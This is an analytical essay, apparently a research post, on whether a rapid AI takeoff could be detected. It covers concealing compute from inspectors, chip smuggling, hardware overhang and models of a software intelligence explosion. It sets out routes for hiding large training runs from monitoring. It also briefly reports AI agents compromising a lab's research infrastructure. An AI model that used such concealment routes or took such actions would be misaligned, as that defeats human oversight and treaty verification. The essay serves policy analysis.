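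So the American public had almost no warning, the Soviet government had years of it, and German scientists who knew the physics well were astonished. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that the comparison with AI is poor, because a gigawatt data center needs thousands of construction workers and giant cooling units that satellites can see. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could hide the building, but neighbors could see the buildings at Oak Ridge too. The secret was what happened inside them. Flyorov's clue, the missing papers, would be less useful today because AI companies have been publishing less for years for commercial reasons, and one more missing paper would not stand out.

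### How much compute could a state hide?

Most of the published estimates come from people designing treaties to limit AI, who assume governments are looking hard for hidden chips. Nobody is doing that systematically today.

Parshall considers an operator who wants to train a model with 10^27 operations, about twice as many as Grok 4 used, within two years. At a single site this would take roughly 20,000 H100s, drawing an average of 32 megawatts. The operator could try to hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a much larger factory. Parshall assumes that the factory would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips, because otherwise the added load would be noticeable. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough, so inspectors could visit all of them. They are refineries, steel mills and similar plants that regulators already know well.

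An operator could also split the chips among hundreds of small sites. But even 16 H100s with their cooling use as much electricity as 20 American homes, and they use it around the clock, while most businesses use less at night. A power company has found loads this small before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, from perhaps 4,000 sites at the peak. BC Hydro compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

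These results depend on two assumptions. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might be able to power a large hidden site without the grid. Parshall also assumes that inspectors are checking what every declared data center does. Without a treaty that requires those inspections, a project is easiest to hide inside a known data center.

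Detection also gets harder as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Computing power per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If this continues for five years, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before the other parts of a treaty, such as tracking newly made chips.

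The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is more optimistic about finding chips. Its proposed deal, Plan A, would have the United States and China inspect each other's AI projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly by checking large data centers and customer records. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently.

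The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the untraceable 1.5 percent would be 300,000, about as many as Colossus 1 holds. Running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks.

The group argues that a hidden project would fall behind. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare, so a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. A commenter on the Plan A research post objected that, by the group's median estimate, a secret project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the time of the deal, which might have the processing power of more than a million human brains. (At the 20 petaflops per brain that Hotz's figures imply, it would be closer to 100,000.) The post's author replied that the estimate does not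 yet account for the chance of detection, and that the plan restricts progress in algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to secret projects.

That reply makes sense with the treaty in place, but without one, nothing restricts algorithmic research, and whoever finds the right algorithm might need only a small share of the world's chips.

### Chips in other countries

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much hardware can move unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That total is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The paper combines two estimates, one based on indictments and reports of missing chips, and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. Public allegations covered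 almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect only a quarter of the chips that leave legal channels.

In one case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reported that smuggled chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian shippers. But the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so they are stronger evidence that hardware can disappear from view than that anyone has gathered it for one secret project.

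Chinese companies can also rent chips located abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites an estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents, enough to increase China's access to compute by at least 80 percent. Satellite images can reveal the data center, in Malaysia or elsewhere, but not that the user is in Beijing. The cloud company can usually tell where the user is. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that cloud companies collect data on how their clients use the chips and know who rents large amounts.

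Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). License applications should give the US government a better record of who uses which chips. The public may not see that record, and a tenant who rents through a front company could still avoid appearing in it.

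### A warning that is always on

The third premise, that outsiders can see a project gathering resources, holds fairly well for buildings and large chip purchases but poorly for how the chips are then used. The fourth premise, that seeing the buildup gives a useful warning, has the same problem across the industry as it had with Alphabet's hardware. AI companies have been at record levels for years by almost every measure in the table without a takeoff, so those levels are not a reliable sign that one is imminent. Spending on computing infrastructure was 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, more than three times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, and Grok 4's training run was fifty times the EU's reporting threshold.

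Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a takeoff begins. If data centers set new records every year whether or not a takeoff is coming, another record leaves the chance at 5 percent. A sign that appeared before 90 percent of takeoffs and in only 10 percent of other years would raise it to 32 percent. Records for chips and buildings help estimate how much hardware a takeoff could use, but they are poor predictors of when one will begin.

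A change in how a company uses its chips would be a better sign. For example, it might keep adding chips while serving fewer customers, or its staff might warn people about an unreleased model. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers, who can report things that meters and photographs don't show.

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued against relying on economic output as a warning sign. AI that can do most people's work ought to make the economy grow much faster, but that growth may come years after the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return is the date that matters. The two events may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time.

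One of Kokotajlo's examples is an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. That is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might gladly pay it for brilliant strategic advice. Companies may also need years to build factories and robots that use a new AI, while a political or military takeover could be quicker. Or governments could keep their best systems for themselves, so that little of the new ability reaches the market. Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850.

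He admits that the historical comparison is loose, and that output could also accelerate first, as Christiano expects. He claims only that the two dates are weakly connected. He also describes a case in which profitable AI products alarm everyone before the growth figures move, so people may not be caught by surprise even if economic statistics give little warning.

Kokotajlo seems right about output, and more simply, the figures may come too late to reveal a takeoff of less than a year. Statistical agencies publish their first estimates of a quarter's output about a month after it ends and revise them for years. If a company used its best AI only for its own research, most of the benefit would not appear in those figures until the company had something to sell.

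## Sudden progress on hardware already in place

The data centers that companies have visibly been building for years could also make the last step to AGI very fast. If somebody finds a much better method, they can run it on the chips bought for today's models, so capability could jump without new permits, power contracts or chip orders. This hardware overhang argument dates from 2010, when hardly anyone was building data centers for AI.

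### A late breakthrough finds more spare hardware

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (the "singularity" is roughly the arrival of superintelligence), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) examined a forecast that was common at the time. The forecast was that processing power beyond that of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, the software would follow within two more, and human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

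They doubted that software would follow so reliably. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved to match. He suggested that AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

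Shulman and Sandberg considered how much spare hardware would exist when somebody finished the first human-level AI. If hardware is the limit, somebody builds the AI as soon as the biggest affordable computer can barely run it. That leaves little computing power for more copies, so the takeoff can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limit, chips keep getting cheaper for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after a good enough computer became affordable. The money that once bought one such computer now buys about a thousand, and the AI can run on all of them immediately.

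So the later AGI arrives, the sharper the takeoff should be. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

But his reason for expecting a late breakthrough also weakens the rest of the argument. If 10,000 researchers can't do ten years of work in one, a million copies of an AI researcher may not be much faster than a thousand. Anna Salamon (2011), in her own version of the argument, suggested that a project could avoid this problem because software can run faster on faster hardware. It could use its spare computing power to speed up each AI instead of making more of them. That would shorten the wait for insights, but not for experiments to finish.

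### Stored data and human culture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance for a while. A project with working software and plenty of available chips can improve its AI just by running it on more chips, even if the next insight is very hard to find.

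Bostrom applied the same idea to stored knowledge. An AI that suddenly became able to read as well as a person could read the whole internet and quickly learn from what people took centuries to write. Language models have made such a jump less likely, because developers trained them on most of the good public text long before the models could do a researcher's work. A method that learned more from each page may still allow some further gain from the same text.

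The same argument applies to the rest of human culture. An AGI in the Stone Age would have had almost nothing to work with. In 1995 it would have had a small internet and few ways to act through it. Today it could rent computers, pay people, and copy millions of free programs, and nobody would have to build any of this for it. An AI's ability to learn from this culture could increase suddenly if it needs a certain level of judgment to tell good information from bad. A system below that level would absorb errors along with facts, while a slightly better one could teach itself from the same material. This is speculative, and current models seem to have become better at judging information gradually.

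### How many workers could the existing chips run?

The size of the hardware overhang depends on how much computing a human-level AI needs, and the human brain is the only working example of intelligence at that level. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, surveyed estimates of the brain's computing power. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. One of his methods, based on the signals that pass between neurons, gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

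Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion (about 2 × 10^15) operations per second, using the 8-bit numbers common in AI. On paper, a single H100 could run two workers at 10^15 operations per second each. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, enough for 32 million workers. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be enough for 3.4 million. A method that needed only a tenth of the computing would make these worker counts ten times as high. The table repeats the calculation with Hotz's figure for the brain and with the top of Carlsmith's range.

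| Operations per second for one worker | All running chips | All chips, tenfold better method | OpenAI's chips | OpenAI's chips, tenfold better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 32 million | 320 million | 3.4 million | 34 million |
| 2 × 10^16 (Hotz) | 1.6 million | 16 million | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10^17 (top of range) | 320,000 | 3.2 million | 34,000 | 340,000 |

These workers run around the clock, so each works about as many hours as four full-time employees. The chip counts are also a year old. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 40 million H100-equivalents were running by December 2026, which would multiply the world figures by about 2.5. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped more computing power in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone than OpenAI had been using at the end of 2025.

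The number of workers that existing chips could support depends greatly on how much computation it takes to match the brain. Carlsmith gave a chance of just under 10 percent that it takes more than 10^21 operations per second. At 10^21, all the chips running at the end of 2025 could support only 32 workers. But even the smallest number in the table, 34,000, is far more than the number of researchers at any AI company.

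Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case may also need correcting, given this sum. It otherwise looks like a good description of the past decade, since the leading companies train models about as large as they can afford. Shulman and Sandberg expected that running the first human-level AI would take nearly all its makers' computing power. With current methods, however, training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A cluster that did this in three months would average about 6.4 × 10^19 operations per second, enough to run 64,000 AI workers at 10^15 operations per second each as soon as training ended. A company that can barely afford to train a human-level AI may therefore already have the hardware to run a very large number of copies.

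Estimates based on real AI systems give similarly large numbers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated how many of today's AI agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027. Agents using the most capable models would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips would run 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees. Changing the model multiplies the hours at least 11-fold without a single extra chip. (Hours are all that this measures, and today's agents still can't do many of the things those employees do.)

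### What the sum leaves out

A count of operations ignores the time chips spend waiting for data from memory and other chips. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) includes memory and communication in the measure of chip performance. Using this measure, Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

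The differences between individual chips are much larger. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once at commercial speeds. Nvidia's GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The newer chip therefore served 41 times as many agents, although it is rated for only about two and a half times as much arithmetic. Millions of older chips might add little to an overhang if the new method needs a very large model, but they could be far more useful than they are today if it needs little memory.

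A very unusual learning method might not suit existing AI chips. These chips are designed to multiply large tables of numbers, so a method that relied on other calculations could waste most of their speed.

Ownership matters too, because nobody controls the whole stock. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) also points out that the chips a company owns may not all be available for AI research. Google had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents running then, but about half of its computing power for AI went to its cloud business, and other parts of the company used some of the rest. By Epoch AI's best guess, DeepMind had slightly under half of the total, so it would have had a little more than twice as much if Google had given it everything.

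Much of the hardware outside the leading labs does work similar to theirs, which would make it easier to repurpose. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Instagram's recommendations come from large transformers. Meta could probably run a successor to today's language models on the same chips that now pick posts and advertisements, but it would lose a lot of advertising revenue.

### OpenAI's 100-fold reallocation

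Companies have already moved chips to new uses without outsiders noticing. On July 9, 2026, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) disclosed that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI models that write and test code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The number of word fragments its internal agents used rose about 22-fold over the same period.

A share that grows 100-fold must start at 1 percent or less, but OpenAI didn't give the actual figures. A rise from 0.05 to 5 percent would be a modest change in the research budget, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would mean that half of the company's research compute was going to a new use. Outsiders could not have told the two apart from satellite images or accounts, and they learned of the change afterward from a product announcement. OpenAI warned that these figures show how much its staff use AI, not how much faster research goes.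 It was also adding chips throughout, so compute for coding may have grown without taking much from other research.

Another reallocation took only a week. On August 7, OpenAI moved its model Astra to more secure computers after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, GPU use for Astra-class models in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59.2 percent, while other models' use rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that about an eighth of the computing power used for reinforcement learning moved from Astra-class models to other models within the week. The public learned of the shift in September.

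In both cases OpenAI moved chips between jobs it already knew how to do. Moving them to a method nobody has used at scale would be harder.

### Are the chips too busy?

Shulman and Sandberg imagined a future in which computing power was cheap and plentiful by the time the software for AGI arrived, but in 2026 it was scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year. No company has a large stock of idle chips, so one that finds a better algorithm has to take chips away from other work.

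Taking chips away from serving customers is expensive. OpenAI's annualized revenue is more than $40 billion, or at least $3.3 billion a month. If it stopped serving everyone for a month, it would lose that revenue and many of its customers, and it could not keep the shutdown secret.

Because computing capacity is scarce, companies also use up small efficiency improvements quickly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company cut its cost of serving models by 20 percent by improving low-level code, some of which the model rewrote itself. The same chips can then serve 25 percent more. If half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were serving customers, this would be like adding more than 200,000 chips, but demand exceeds capacity, so customers would soon use them. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold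 gain takes about two years, and companies will put each improvement to use as it arrives, so a sudden jump requires most of the gain to come at once.

Engineering would cause further delay. OpenAI's researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, find the bugs and fit it into a main training run, and a failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. In July 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training relied on and then restored it with new restrictions. Reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted, and for the latest models the company paused it for two weeks. A new way of learning would require much more rebuilding than this change in security rules did.

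A more efficient method can free up chips, which weakens the objection that every chip is already in use. If a company can serve its existing customers with a tenth of its chips, the other nine-tenths become available for other work. It could use them to cut prices and sell more, and competitors might push it to do so. But a company that thought it was close to superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep them for research.

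If the new method reduces only the compute needed for training, a company can start by running the AI on its research chips, which serve no customers. At OpenAI, these made up about half of total compute in 2025, or 850,000 H100-equivalents. At Hotz's estimate of 20 petaflops per human brain, they could run about 85,000 AI workers.

The engineering objection gives good reason to doubt a takeoff within days, but a sudden takeoff can last up to a year. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, those 850,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 17 days. A project could spend six months on failed attempts and debugging and still have time for several runs of that size. AI already does some of this engineering. In the work on serving costs, GPT-5.6 started and monitored the training of a small model that guesses GPT-5.6's next words, and intervened when hardware failed.

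An overhang provides only one jump, however large. Once the new method is running on every chip its owner can get, further progress requires either more chips, which means waiting for factories and data centers, or better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems might keep improving the software themselves, without waiting for new hardware.

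## Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed number of chips

A company that has moved all its chips to a new method can still improve the method. Its AI systems look for better algorithms, which make the AI more capable on the same chips, and a more capable AI may find the next algorithm sooner. If each round took less time than the last, the company could go from AGI to superintelligence without ordering another chip. Outsiders who track construction sites and chip sales would see nothing unusual.

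An intelligence explosion depends on machine researchers improving faster than research problems get harder. Because good ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, machines could do all the research and still make slower progress every year. An explosion therefore might not follow once machines can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

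### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up with human labor and chips held fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their model links algorithmic efficiency (A), AI capability (C) and research effort (R). Research effort combines the work of human and AI researchers with the experiments they run.

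Each link is measured by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If A rises by one percent, the flow of new improvements changes for two reasons. First, the remaining ideas may be harder or easier to find, and φ is the size of this effect. Second, the AI is more capable, which adds research effort and so produces more improvements. The size of this second effect is the product of the elasticities along the chain. The last of these, from research effort to new improvements, is λ.

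The growth rate of A is the flow of improvements divided by A itself. It rises only if the flow rises by more than one percent when A rises by one percent:

φ + λ × (effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

In industries from farming to chipmaking, φ is well below 1, so progress there slows unless research effort keeps growing. Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives a condition with three terms:

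λ/(1 − φ) × (effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

The first term is the return to research. If research effort grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency grows at that rate multiplied by the return.

### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to be roughly tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.

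For the third term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each increase in training compute by a factor of about 2.7 is associated with a score roughly 6.5 points higher. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute would, so the third term is 6.5. Tripling algorithmic efficiency would then add about seven points.

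The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured the middle term directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly, starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time could not show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point. The product of all three terms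 is then about 0.56, well below 1.

With a product of 0.56, AI still speeds research up. If the terms stayed constant, the loop would multiply the growth that comes from adding chips and staff by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. But if chips and staff stopped growing, progress would gradually slow. For the product to reach 1 over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, citing a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Engineers' gains on their own tasks also overstate the gain in research effort, which depends on experiments too. On the other hand, the return to research may be higher than 1. One 2026 estimate puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are included. The table shows the product under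 different assumptions, all with research effort tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Product if staff are 2 times as productive | Product if staff are 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, but the inputs are so uncertain that a result of 0.56 is weak evidence of how far away the threshold is.

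### Why the middle term is probably rising

The estimate of 0.09 is an average over a period in which AI went from helping researchers a little to helping them a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the middle term is increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Researchers can use a model to help train its successor if it can finish programming tasks, but not if it only writes slightly better paragraphs.

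A late rise may not show up in an average. If the first 8 of the 16 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the middle term would have been 0.17 in the second half, already above the threshold of 0.15. The fourfold figure is itself doubtful, however.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle term from spending. A lab can get more AI research done by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Estimates based on a 2023 study imply that using a model one point higher on the index increases research as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. If labs spend their money where it helps most, the middle term equals this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers.

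If a lab spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, the middle term would be only 0.015 to 0.03. To reach 0.15, it would have to spend at least half. This method gives a much lower figure than the staff survey, but it also explains why the term should rise as companies hand over more work to AI. No lab publishes the share it spends on AI researchers, but OpenAI reports a 100-fold increase in the share of its research compute used for internal coding, which suggests that spending on AI researchers is growing quickly from a small base.

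### How scarce chips could limit AI researchers

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that progress could accelerate on fixed hardware.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

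F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the labor of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other.

With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). One unit of each input gives an output of 1. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labor raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As labor grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks toward zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so adding AI researchers could at most double research output.

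| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At 0.9 it is 512, which is too high to rule out a sudden takeoff. So knowing that compute and labor are complements, meaning that σ is below 1, is not enough to tell us whether progress would be slow.

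In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use σ to derive the conditions for explosive growth in the quality of algorithms on fixed chips. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, so an explosion needs φ above 1. Each improvement would have to make the next ones so much easier to find that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs φ + λ > 1, which could well be true.

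### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace labor with compute should buy a lot more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change its mix.

The study uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database and compute prices from GPU rental rates. Pay came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The study then estimates σ in two ways.

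The first version compares research compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. It gives an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of σ = 2.58, so labor can easily replace compute, and a fixed number of chips puts no ceiling on the pace of research.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, so it measures research compute by the number of frontier-size training runs that compute could support. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding frontier-size experiments would not increase research progress.

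The two versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose, as each new generation of models used so much more compute that cheaper chips did not make up for it. Companies also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the version that uses the price of a calculation, companies bought so much more compute as it got cheaper that their total spending on it rose, as they would if it could replace labor. In the version that uses the price of an experiment, they paid the higher price because they could not do without the experiments.

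Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is right, but they point out that if the first were correct, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should not have changed the result, and it changed it completely. The contrast between the two versions remained when they left out 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research, and when they used DeepMind alone. Another way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89. They describe their robustness results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on research output, though a very high one.

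The second estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcounts changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Josh You that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute that year went to final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

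Both versions also assume that companies could buy whatever mix of people and chips was cheapest for the research they wanted. In practice, a fast-growing lab can't train new staff instantly, pays many of them in shares of uncertain value, and may get its compute through a partnership at an unusual price. I don't think we can tell from these data whether chips would limit AI researchers.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes testing the question directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both.

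### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even if research produces many new algorithms, they might be of little use on the same chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past decade's measured progress in algorithms helped only large training runs. The usual model of AI progress omits this dependence on scale. It sets capability equal to A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms could raise capability forever on fixed compute.

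Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The function min(A, T) returns the smaller of the two numbers, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, the training run is too small to use further improvements. The table shows both models with training compute fixed at 100.

| Algorithm quality (A) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
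|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten in both models, but in the second, raising A further adds nothing until the company trains with more compute. Under that model, a company could automate all its research and find better algorithms but still have to wait for a data center before capability increased further.

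A company with a fixed number of chips could still raise its training compute, T, about tenfold by giving up its experiments, as OpenAI could have done in 2024. In this model the highest possible capability is T², so it would rise about 100-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the objection. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. They had little reason to look for algorithms that got more and more out of a small training run, although academic researchers with few chips do this to some extent. If compute stopped growing, or a company told its AI to improve itself on fixed hardware, research might turn toward that kind of algorithm, a shift economists call directed technical change.

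This reply seems reasonable to me, but it shows only that past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could find under different conditions. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. The next learning method could also depend on scale for more fundamental reasons than developers' habits, and AI researchers would then face the same limit as human ones.

### The case for a software explosion

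The research organization Forethought has made the most detailed case that progress could accelerate on fixed chips. Davidson explained the main idea with an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AGI writes three research papers in three months, and the results make it run twice as efficiently, so the same chips can now run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AGIs finish it in two months, and progress speeds up even though the research got harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down.

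Progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research effort as the one before. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this condition as r > 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles.

This is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If AI does all the research, experiments are not a limit, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the second and third terms in that condition multiply to 1, leaving only the return to research. They estimated that return at 1, so full automation would put progress on the border between speeding up and slowing down. Davidson said in 2023 that the evidence from image-recognition algorithms was also borderline, with each doubling of efficiency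 taking slightly less than twice the work of the last.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assumed full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They also assumed efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

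To see how much r matters, suppose software efficiency normally doubles about every eight months and automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes one month. If nothing else slows progress, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would take the following times.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 months | About 1,500 years |
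| 0.8 | 1.2 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.6 months | 2.5 months |

If efficiency kept improving at its recent pace of about a tripling a year, a thousandfold gain would take more than six years. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 would be enough for a sudden takeoff if a gain of that size carried AI from AGI to superintelligence. The bottom of their range would rule out a sudden takeoff.

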